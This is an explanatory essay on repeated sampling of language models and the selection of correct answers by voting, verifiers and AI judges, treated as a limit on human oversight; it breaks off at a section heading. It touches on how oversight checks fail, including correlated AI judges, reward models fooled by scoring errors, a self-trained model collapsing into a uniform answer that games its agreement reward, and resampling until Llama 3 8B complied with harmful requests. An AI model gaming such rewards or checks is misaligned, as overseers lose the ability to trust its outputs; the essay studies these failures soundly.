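# Generating a correct answer and recognizing it: selection as a limit on AI oversight

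## Producing a correct answer and picking it out

Repeated sampling is a way to get better results from a language model by asking it the same question many times and returning one of the answers. For this to work, the model has to produce a correct answer at least once, and a person or a program has to pick that answer out. Being able to pick out the correct answer matters to people who supervise AI systems, because models increasingly do work that their supervisors cannot easily check.

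Suppose a model answers a hard question 100 times and three of the answers are right. The user must choose one. If she picks at random, her chance of success is 3%, the same as if she had asked once. If she can recognize a right answer, she succeeds every time.

Real cases can be more lopsided. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro one problem from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, 200 times. The correct answer, 601, came up once, and the wrong answer 1 came up 124 times, so choosing the most common answer would have failed. The researchers then had the same model grade each solution repeatedly. The correct solution got an average score of 0.98, the best-scoring wrong answer 0.76 and the most common answer 0.36, so grading identified the correct solution. They chose this problem as an illustration, though.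 On the full 15-problem exam, the model produced a correct answer to 11 problems, and their grading procedure returned a correct answer to eight.

### Coverage and how to estimate it

A model gives different answers to the same prompt because the software picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, according to probabilities the model assigns. One different token early on can lead to a different solution. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one try and at 0.8 when it had 100. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which raises the chance that at least one is right but makes the typical answer worse.

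Each answer, or each complete attempt at a longer task, is a sample. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct; programmers call it pass@k. Selection is any procedure that returns one answer from the set, and returned-answer accuracy is the share of problems for which that answer is correct. Coverage equals the returned-answer accuracy a user would get with an oracle verifier, a checker that makes no mistakes. Researchers can compute coverage because they have the answer key, but a user with a new question doesn't have one.

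The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and note whether any is right, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number N, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample subsets that contain only wrong answers. Averaging the result over problems gives the benchmark's coverage.

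In the case above, with N = 100 and c = 3, a subset of ten samples misses every correct answer if all three are among the 90 samples left out. This happens with probability 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98, or about 0.727, so pass@10 is about 0.273. A simpler estimate uses the 3% success rate to compute 1 − 0.97¹⁰, which gives 0.263. Chen and colleagues showed that this estimate is too low on average. It amounts to drawing with replacement, so the same wrong sample can be counted twice.

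In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a DeepSeek model tried to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On some mathematics problems in the same study, 1% or fewer of the samples were correct.

Coverage also counts lucky guesses as successes. In one group of logic puzzles that Zhao and colleagues gave to Gemini, each puzzle asks for three yes-or-no answers, so only eight combinations are possible. Two hundred random guesses would almost certainly include the right one, so 100% coverage on those puzzles is very weak evidence that Gemini can solve them. Guessing is a smaller problem when answers are open-ended. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the official answers to grade-school word problems, and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them.

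### From coverage to the returned answer

If selection returns one of the samples, a correct answer can come back only if the set contains one. It follows that

returned-answer accuracy = coverage × the chance of selecting a correct answer when one exists

Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, uses this identity to show how a user can misallocate a budget. In his invented example, the user has 12 units, and each sample takes one unit and is right 20% of the time. One selector takes another 0.1 units per sample and finds a correct answer, when there is one, 65% of the time. The budget then covers ten samples, with coverage of 0.893 and returned-answer accuracy of 0.580. A better selector takes another 0.8 units per sample and succeeds 95% of the time. The budget then covers only six samples and coverage drops to 0.738, but accuracy rises to 0.701.

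Something similar happens in measured data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, asked models to predict which position a particular Hacker News user would take in a discussion, given that user's earlier comments. When they sampled Gemini Flash in the ordinary way and had it pick the most consistent answer, coverage (the share of tasks where the right position was among the predictions) was 33.8%. The model chose the right position on 81% of those covered tasks, for an accuracy of about 27%. Prompting it for a range of different predictions more than doubled coverage, to 73.2%, but the model chose correctly on only 34.8% of covered tasks, so accuracy fell slightly, to about 25%. Much of the extra coverage probably came just from variety, because the discussions offered about six positions on average, and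 naming four of six at random would cover two-thirds of the tasks.

The identity holds for a whole benchmark if the second factor is the share of *covered* problems on which selection succeeds. Emadi warns that averaging each factor over all problems and then multiplying generally gives the wrong number. For example, if coverage and the selection chance are both 1 on an easy problem and both 0.1 on a hard one, true accuracy averages 0.505, while the product of the averages is about 0.30. The identity also fails if the selector may write a new answer.

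Comparing coverage with the accuracy of the selected answer shows whether errors come from generation or selection. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reanalyzed the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had collected from a small Llama model on grade-school mathematics. Coverage reached 100%, but the most common answer was right on 87% of the problems. All the remaining errors were therefore failures of selection, which more samples could not fix. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, found both kinds of failure when they drew 16 samples per question from three newer reasoning models on 150 competition problems. Coverage was 87.7%, and the most common answer was right 78.4% of the time. A correct answer was present in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, while no selection method could have helped in the other 57% because the models had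 not produced one.

### Ways of selecting

Six kinds of selector recur in the research.

- Majority voting, or self-consistency, returns the final answer that appears most often, which suits numbers and short answers better than essays.
- A reward model is a model that has learned to score answers from human preferences or correctness labels, and best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n samples.
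- A test suite runs each candidate program on prepared inputs and accepts it if the outputs match, which vouches only for the behavior that the tests exercise.
- A proof checker such as Lean confirms mechanically that a proof establishes a statement, provided someone has written both in its formal language.
- An AI judge is a language model that reads answers and grades them or compares them in pairs.
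- A person reads the answers and decides, which Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, describe as often expensive, noisy and hard to scale.

All of these except voting are verifiers, meaning that they accept, reject or score an individual answer. The same model can judge better or worse depending on the method it uses. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the selector chose among five complete attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. A judge that scored only the transcripts of the attempts picked a successful one on 74 tasks. The paper's own method, an agent running on the same underlying model, did so on 80. The gains from selection can be modest when single attempts are already good. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge compared attempts in a tournament. On one of the paper's benchmarks, a single attempt succeeded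 76.1% of the time and the selected attempt 78.2%, while coverage was 84.4%.

### Two quantities with one name

Papers use the phrase "generation-verification gap" for two different things. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use it to mean coverage minus returned-answer accuracy. A large value means that the model produces correct answers that the selector fails to return. We call this difference the selection gap from here on.

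*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap, here called the verification advantage, as the accuracy that a model's answers gain when a verifier, often the same model, filters or reweights them. If 40 of 100 answers are right and the model keeps 50 of them, 30 of which are right, accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap is 20 points. A large gap is a good sign because it means the verifier's judgments help separate right answers from wrong ones. Unlike the selection gap, the verification advantage can be negative, which happens when the verifier prefers wrong answers.

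When the verifier keeps a single answer, the two quantities fit together:

coverage − single-sample accuracy = selection gap + verification advantage

For a given set of samples, a better selector therefore shrinks the selection gap and raises the verification advantage by the same amount. Both are large when coverage is far above single-sample accuracy and the selector closes about half of that difference. For example, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi gave Gemini 200 problems from the LiveBench Math benchmark. Gemini solved 104 with a single attempt at each. When it graded 200 of its own attempts at each problem and selected one, it answered 135 correctly. At least one attempt was correct on 164 problems, summed across the three subtasks. The verification advantage was thus 31 problems and the selection gap 29. Each is about 15 percentage points, so a reader told only that the "generation-verification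 gap" was about 15 points could not tell which was meant, or whether the result was good or bad.

| Task and selector | One sample | Selected answer | Coverage | Verification advantage | Selection gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench Math, model grades its own answers | 52.0% | 67.5% | 82.0% | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, majority vote | 42.9% | 47.4% | 81.0% | 4.5 | 33.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, combined verifiers | 42.9% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 29.2 | 8.9 |
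| HumanEval, model's own confidence | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 6.8 | 33.0 |

The GPQA rows come from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who sampled 100 answers per question from a Llama model on graduate-level science questions. Replacing the vote with a weighted combination of reward models and AI judges moved about 25 points from the selection gap to the verification advantage, without changing the model that wrote the answers. The questions are multiple-choice, so some of the coverage comes from lucky guesses. In the HumanEval row, Chen and colleagues chose, from 100 programs, the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token. This did better than a single try, but achieved only about a sixth of the improvement a perfect selector would have achieved.

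### Why selection is an oversight problem

A person who supervises an AI system is often in the same position as the user with 100 answers, only three of which are right. She cannot use the good work if she cannot tell it from the rest.

She also cannot reward it. Developers train models by reinforcing the outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly, so training is limited by how well the rater can judge those outputs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) argue that superhuman performance will require training in settings where people may not know the correct solutions and so cannot give feedback. As a substitute, they rewarded a mathematics model whenever its answer agreed with the majority of its own samples. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. But on the largest of their training sets, performance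 on new problems peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end the model was writing near-random text followed by the same answer to almost every problem. The reward was high because the samples agreed, and the procedure could not detect that the answers were wrong.

Certifying a particular piece of work is harder still. A supervisor may have to vouch, for instance, that a program has no security hole. A system that answers correctly nine times in ten may be well worth using, but she cannot tell from that record whether this program is one of the failures. She needs to check the individual answer, and if her check sometimes accepts wrong answers, that limits what she can achieve however many samples she draws.

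Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on work they cannot reliably judge unaided. Many of these proposals rest on the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one, which researchers dispute. Recognizing a correct answer is also harder for some people than for others. Someone trying to break into a computer system learns at once whether an attempt has worked, so his success rate is close to coverage. A supervisor reading a long research plan gets no such signal, so her success rate is limited to returned-answer accuracy.

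## Mathematical analysis: how checking errors limit repeated sampling

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1−p)^N, so

coverage = 1 − (1−p)^N

Each extra sample multiplies the chance that every sample is wrong by 1−p, so coverage approaches 100% exponentially fast. With p = 0.1, ten samples give coverage of 65% and fifty give 99.5%. If the user's verifier is imperfect, her success rate also rises with N, but it levels off below 100%, at a value that depends on how often the verifier errs and how often the model is right.

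### Why coverage rises slowly on a whole benchmark

On real benchmarks, coverage usually improves much more slowly than this formula predicts. Brown and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law, with the negative logarithm of average coverage close to c·N^(−b) for some constants c and b. When coverage is high, this quantity nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 0.5, cutting that share by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many samples.

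*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how exponential progress on each problem can average out to a power law. Suppose the problems' success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all N samples fail on a problem is (1−p)^N, which averages 1/(N+1) across the problems, so ten samples leave 9% of them unsolved and 100 leave 1%. If every problem had a success rate of 50% instead, ten samples would leave only 0.1% unsolved. The difference comes from the problems with very low success rates. After N samples, the model has almost certainly solved any problem with p far above 1/N and almost certainly failed any with p far below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/N.

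If the density of success rates p behaves like C·p^(b−1) near zero, then for large N the negative logarithm of coverage approaches C·Γ(b)·N^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in coverage is a sign that the benchmark has a tail of very hard problems. They confirmed the pattern for the Pythia models on 128 competition mathematics problems, where failure fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law on average. They also explained an exception, in which average failure fell faster than any power law when other researchers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests. Every request succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests.

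Because of this tail, an average success rate can badly overstate what sampling will achieve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a Llama model solved competition problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have given 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### The ceiling set by false acceptances

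Suppose a verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t (the true acceptance rate) and a wrong one with probability f (the false acceptance rate). The user returns one of the accepted answers, chosen at random. If the verifier rejects every answer, she returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1−p). The verifier therefore accepts a random sample with probability

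s = a + f(1−p)

It accepts at least one of N samples with probability 1 − (1−s)^N. Whichever accepted answer the user picks, it is correct with probability a/s, the verifier's precision on this problem. Multiplying the two gives Iyengar's formula:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1−s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the probability of success rises toward a/s but never exceeds it. More samples make the verifier more likely to accept at least one answer, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. The same formula applies if the user draws samples one at a time and stops at the first one accepted.

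With p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the verifier correctly judges 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. But wrong answers are nine times as common as correct ones, so a = 0.09 and f(1−p) = 0.09, and half of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. At N = 10, coverage is 65% and success is 43%. At N = 100, coverage is almost 100% and success is 50%, and further sampling does not improve success.

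Writing the ceiling as odds shows how the model and the verifier each contribute:

odds that an accepted answer is correct = p/(1−p) × t/f

Here the odds are 1/9 × 9, or 1 to 1. To raise the ceiling to 99%, the user needs odds of 99 to 1, so t/f must be 891. If t stays at 0.9, the false acceptance rate must be about one in a thousand. Harder problems require an even lower rate. If p is 0.01, the original verifier's ceiling is only 8%, although 500 samples would give coverage above 99%.

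Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had earlier pointed out, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, that such a ceiling holds however many samples are drawn. They concluded that repeated sampling from a weak model can never match a strong model whose accuracy on a single try is higher than the weak model's a/s. In the example above, a model that is right 55% of the time on its first attempt beats any number of samples from the weaker one.

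### When selection is the binding constraint

The formula also tells a user what to improve. The table starts from the same example and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Success at N = 2 | Success at N = 10 | Success at N = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (p = 0.1, t = 0.9, f = 0.1) | 16% | 43% | 50% |
| Twice as many samples | 27% | 49% | 50% |
| Halve f to 0.05 | 17% | 51% | 67% |
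| Raise t to 1 | 18% | 46% | 53% |
| Double p to 0.2 | 31% | 66% | 69% |

At N = 2, drawing more samples helps a great deal, while a better verifier hardly helps. By N = 100, selection has become the limit, so more samples add almost nothing, but halving the false acceptance rate adds 17 points. The change happens when N is a few times 1/s, because by then the verifier has almost certainly accepted at least one sample. In the example, 1/s is about 5.6, and 16 samples already achieve 96% of the ceiling. Users can check whether they have reached this point by measuring p, t and f on problems with known answers and calculating (1−s)^N, the probability that the verifier accepts none of the N samples. If the result is close to zero, more samples will barely help.

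A better generator still helps at this point. Doubling p raises the ceiling slightly more than halving f does, because it makes correct answers more common and wrong ones rarer. But this calculation assumes that f stays the same when p doubles, and Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs pass a fixed test suite more often.

Iyengar proved that, for small budgets, false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most N × f. If the verifier wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand, a user who draws ten samples loses at most one percentage point this way. False rejections can matter more. With one sample, the success rate is tp, so adding a verifier can only lower it. In Iyengar's analysis of a coding agent, a single unfiltered attempt fixed the bug 32.5% of the time. When an AI judge could veto the attempt, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and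 the agent had no second attempt.

So far we have treated a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. If wrong answers do harm, drawing more samples can make the user worse off. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −1, and the verifier again has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Half the problems are easy (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.01). Accepted answers are right 90% of the time on the easy problems and 8% of the time on the hard ones. The average value per problem is 0.16 with one sample, peaks at 0.23 with three, then declines and eventually becomes slightly negative. By the third sample, the verifier has accepted an answer to most of the easy problems, so most of the answers it accepts later are wrong answers to hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues found the same effect in real programs, where the best number of attempts was often below ten.

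### When asking more judges hurts

One way to reduce false acceptances is to ask several judges, or the same judge several times, and accept an answer only if most of the verdicts are favorable. This works very well if the judges err independently. With nine such judges, each with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a wrong answer would get a favorable majority less than once in a thousand times, and the ceiling in the example would rise from 50% to 99%.

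But suppose one wrong answer in ten is so plausible that every judge accepts it, and all the judges reject the rest. Each judge still has a false acceptance rate of 0.1, but a majority vote now has the same rate however many judges there are, so the ceiling stays at 50%.

Iyengar covers both cases by giving each answer its own probability q that a judge will accept it. A majority of many judges accepts the answer if q is above one half and rejects it if q is below. Voting among judges thus exaggerates whatever most of them already believe, including their mistakes. Write T₁ and F₁ for the true and false acceptance rates of one judge, and T_k and F_k for those of a majority of k judges, where k is odd. Since the ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates, k judges lower it exactly when

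F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁

In words, asking more judges hurts if majority voting inflates false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

Accepting more wrong answers does not by itself lower the ceiling. In one of Iyengar's examples, the model is right 40% of the time. For 60% of the wrong answers, each judge has a 75% chance of accepting the answer, and for the rest, the chance is 5%. One judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60%. If 90% of correct answers convince every judge and 10% convince none, the panel accepts no more correct answers than one judge does, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If instead every correct answer has a 60% chance of convincing each judge, one judge accepts 60% of correct answers and the panel accepts all of them, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

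Real judges can meet the condition or fail it. Iyengar used verdicts from eight AI judges to compare one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls. On competition mathematics, the majority accepted, in relative terms, 5% more of the wrong answers but only 3% more of the correct ones. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though its average barely changed. On graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, and the ceiling rose on 86% of the questions. The condition describes the limit of many samples; with few samples, the extra judging also changes how often the verifier rejects all of them.

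### Why independence fails

The success formula assumes that samples are independent given the problem, meaning that whether one is correct and accepted does not depend on the others. This holds for separate draws from the same prompt if the verifier grades each by itself. It fails if the model sees its earlier attempts or the verifier compares answers with one another. Assuming independence between different judges, models or problems is more problematic.

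Judges' errors tend to coincide. If n judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of r, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n−1)r times what it would be if they were independent. In that sense, the panel is worth

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.4 even an unlimited panel is worth only 2.5 independent judges.

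Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item on average. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

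More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, while five smaller open-weight models were equivalent to 2.8. This effective number of independent judges does not measure accuracy. The majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93% of the time, compared with 71% for the five smaller models.

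In two studies, measured item difficulty explained little of judges' tendency to err together. Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained 7% of the shortfall in accuracy, or 14% with a finer measure. Human disagreement could miss items that are easy for people but hard for models. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the smaller models' errors instead, and adjusting for it barely changed the correlation among frontier models on the same test. Neither study established why judges err together.

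Models also tend to fail on the same problems when they generate answers. In Iyengar's data, the success rates of a Llama and a Gemma model on individual mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the samples between the two models added 1.6 points of coverage, but would have added about five if their failures had been independent.

Judges' error rates also differ between problems. On the science questions, how often judges accepted wrong answers to a problem was linked to its difficulty. When Iyengar used the judges' average rates, the formula predicted that nine judge calls would improve success by 10.0 points with 64 samples, but the actual improvement was 4.8. A benchmark's ceiling is the average of each problem's a/s, which can be quite different from the a/s calculated from average rates.

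### What voting converges to

With majority voting, the share of samples giving each answer approaches the probability that the model produces it as N grows, so the model's most likely answer becomes almost certain to win. Accuracy on a problem therefore approaches 100% if that answer is correct and zero if it is wrong. Over a benchmark, accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the most likely answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* calls this limit the modal ceiling.

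The correct answer can win a vote among samples without a majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer that appears only 20% of the time can win if the wrong answers are all different. A fairly common correct answer can also lose. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 check factual claims by choosing among four verdicts. On one claim, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. Voting over very many samples does worse on this claim than taking a single sample, because the vote almost always picks the wrong verdict.

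On a mix of problems, these opposite effects can make accuracy rise and then fall. Chen, Davis and colleagues analyzed a benchmark with two possible answers per problem. The model is right with probability p₁ above one half on easy problems and p₂ below one half on hard ones. Let α be the share of easy problems, and suppose the user has an odd number of samples K and adds two more. With M = (K+1)/2, the change in accuracy is proportional to

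α(2p₁−1)[p₁(1−p₁)]^M − (1−α)(1−2p₂)[p₂(1−p₂)]^M

The first term is the gain on easy problems, and the second is the loss on hard ones. Both shrink as K grows, at rates set by p₁(1−p₁) and p₂(1−p₂).

Take p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.4. The gain shrinks by a factor of 0.13 at each step and the loss by only 0.24, so the gain runs out first. If 60% of the problems are easy, accuracy goes as follows:

| Samples | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
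| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Accuracy is highest with five samples, and with very many, voting does worse than a single answer. In general, accuracy rises and then falls if the first increase in samples improves it and p₁ + p₂ is above 1, which means easy problems are further from 50% than hard ones. (The published theorem swaps some of the cases, but the expression above, from its proof, gives this condition.) If p₁ + p₂ is below 1, as with 0.65 and 0.1, accuracy can fall at first and recover later, because accuracy on the hard problems reaches its limit sooner.

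Chen, Davis and colleagues saw the rise and fall in practice on 500 of the factual claims when they increased the number of samples from 2 to 1,000. With accept/reject selection at fixed error rates, by contrast, the success rate on each problem can stop rising but cannot fall.

### Choosing the highest score

In best-of-N selection, the selected answer's score moves toward the top of the range as N grows. The chance that this answer is correct then depends on the verifier's precision among the highest scores, which may be better or worse than its overall precision.

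Suppose the model is right 10% of the time and the verifier sorts answers into three bands.

| Score | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Precision in the band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 10% | 2% | 36% |
| Good | 80% | 3% | 75% |
| Low | 10% | 95% | 1% |

This verifier is good by the usual measure, since a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 92% of the time, counting ties as half. With ten samples, the highest-scoring answer is right 48% of the time. Success peaks at 54% with about 20 samples. Beyond that, the selected answer comes more and more often from the top band, where most answers are wrong, and success falls to 38% at 100 samples and eventually to 36%. If the user instead picked at random from all the answers rated good or top, her success would rise steadily to 67% as the number of samples grew.

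*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit for continuous scores. Accepting every answer that scores above a threshold gives a true acceptance rate t and a false acceptance rate f. Raising the threshold lowers both, and the plot of t against f is the ROC curve. Its slope near the origin, m, is the ratio t/f when the threshold is so high that almost nothing passes. As N grows, the odds that the top-scoring answer is correct approach p/(1−p) × m, which is the accept/reject ceiling at the strictest possible threshold. If some threshold lets through correct answers and no wrong ones, the success rate approaches 100%.

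When answers are simply right or wrong, more samples can hurt only if answers in a higher range of scores are less likely to be correct than those in a lower range, as in the table. Dorner and colleagues also proved that results from small numbers of samples cannot reveal the limit. Success with two samples depends on how often a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, while success with very many depends on a corner of the curve that has little effect on small trials. On one grade-school problem, best-of-n with different verifiers performed almost identically up to three samples and then diverged.

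#### When quality varies by degree

For essays or research plans, quality is a matter of degree. The simplest model assumes that an answer's quality G and its score P are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation ρ. Quality then splits into a part that the score predicts and a part that it does not:

G = ρP + √(1−ρ²)·Z

where Z is standard normal noise independent of the score. Choosing the highest score tells the user nothing about Z, whose expected value stays at zero. It follows that

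expected quality of the selected answer = ρ × expected maximum of N scores

as Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, also show. The expected maximum is about 1.54 for ten samples, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A verifier with a correlation of 0.5 gets half of each gain. It improves quality by 0.77 standard deviations with ten samples and 1.62 with 1,000.

Under these assumptions, more samples always help, but a poor verifier needs many more of them to achieve the same gain. For very large N, a verifier with correlation ρ needs about N^(1/ρ²) samples to match a perfect one with N, or about N⁴ if the correlation is 0.5. This approximation greatly overestimates the number needed when N is small. With a correlation of 0.5, matching a perfect verifier with ten samples takes about 570 samples, whereas the approximation gives 10,000.

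The exact proportionality is specific to the normal model. In a test with small synthetic programs, Reddy and Karmakar found that a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 0.32 of the perfect verifier's result at 4,096 samples. Some real AI judges had a correlation of about 0.12 but achieved 0.74 of the perfect verifier's result at 32 samples. These judges were good at ranking the best answers, which a correlation over the whole range of answers can fail to show.

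#### Heavy-tailed scoring errors

The gain from selection can also vanish. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true quality V plus an independent error X. A high score can come from high quality or from a large error in the answer's favor. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, an extreme score is almost always due to error.

For example, let V be standard normal and let the error exceed any value x above 1 with probability x^(−3). An error above 10 then occurs once in a thousand samples, while quality above 10 essentially never occurs. Among answers that score above 10, average quality is only about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. Among those that score above 100, roughly one in a million, it is about 0.03. Drawing more samples therefore raises the top score, but the answer selected is of about average quality.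 In the normal model with a correlation of 0.5, by contrast, the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples has an average quality 1.62 standard deviations above the mean.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the average as the threshold rises, provided the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and quality a sufficiently lighter one. They also proved that if the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound as the threshold rises. Both theorems assume that the error is independent of quality, which they think is probably false in practice. For example, if the flaws that win extra points also make an answer worse, a high threshold could leave the user with below-average answers, which independent errors cannot do in the limit.

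Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of text sequences with two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. The scores looked approximately normal in most tests, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched directly for token sequences that one of the models would score highly, but found only small rewards. These tests cannot rule out rarer errors, or heavy tails in other reward models.

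## Voting experiments: when the most common answer is wrong

Majority voting requires no reward model, test suite or judge, so it takes less setup and compute than most ways of choosing among samples. With many samples, it returns the model's most likely answer, and on hard questions that answer is often wrong.

### Self-consistency

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this voting method. Researchers at the time usually had a model write out its reasoning once, choosing the most probable token at each step. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 lines of reasoning per problem and returned the most common final answer. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers.

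"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" tested voting on four language models and averaged the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. The smallest model, UL2, gained much less, from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, UL2 scored zero with and without voting.

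To count votes, a program must detect when two samples give the same answer. Wang and colleagues extracted the number that followed "The answer is", which works well for arithmetic. But two good essays or research plans will almost never match word for word, so each would get one vote. The researchers suggested that voting could extend to open-ended text with a good measure of whether two answers agree. Selection would then depend on the accuracy of that measure.

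### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown and colleagues took sampling much further in *Large Language Monkeys*. They used five benchmarks:

- 128 problems from GSM8K
- 128 problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems
- 130 competition problems that require a formal proof in Lean
- programming-contest problems from CodeContests
- software bugs from SWE-bench Lite

The researchers drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the first four benchmarks. On the fifth, they drew 250 attempts per bug from a DeepSeek model. Coverage rose on all five, and each of these models eventually solved more problems than the stronger GPT-4o did with one attempt. They also tried smaller models on MATH and CodeContests. Gemma 2B's coverage of CodeContests rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, but the Pythia models solved none of its problems in 10,000 attempts.

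Proof checkers and tests can select answers on the last three benchmarks. For the two sets of word problems, Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three stopped improving at around 100 samples. These are the results on MATH for the smaller Llama model, with the selection method that improved most:

| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
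| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Returned-answer accuracy | 40.50% | 41.41% |
| Selection gap (points) | 42.4 | 57.0 |

The additional 9,900 samples produced a correct answer to about 20 more of the 128 problems, but selection returned a correct answer to only about one more.

We should expect this from voting. If the model first solves a problem somewhere between the hundredth and the ten-thousandth sample, its success rate on that problem is probably well below 1%. The correct answer gets a few votes out of thousands, and more samples don't increase its share. Voting selects answers the model already favors, so it discards the rare correct answers that extra sampling adds. A reward model could in principle pick out a rare correct answer, but this one seldom did.

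Some of the gap may come from right answers with faulty reasoning, which a careful selector might reject. When Brown and colleagues read grade-school solutions, they found mostly valid reasoning. Even on the five problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, they judged 11 of 15 solutions valid and one invalid. The other three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong.

But they checked only the grade-school problems, and the widest gap was on MATH. There, the tiny Pythia 160M's coverage rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Many answers in that benchmark are small whole numbers, so much of this gain probably came from guessing.

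### When only one or two samples are correct

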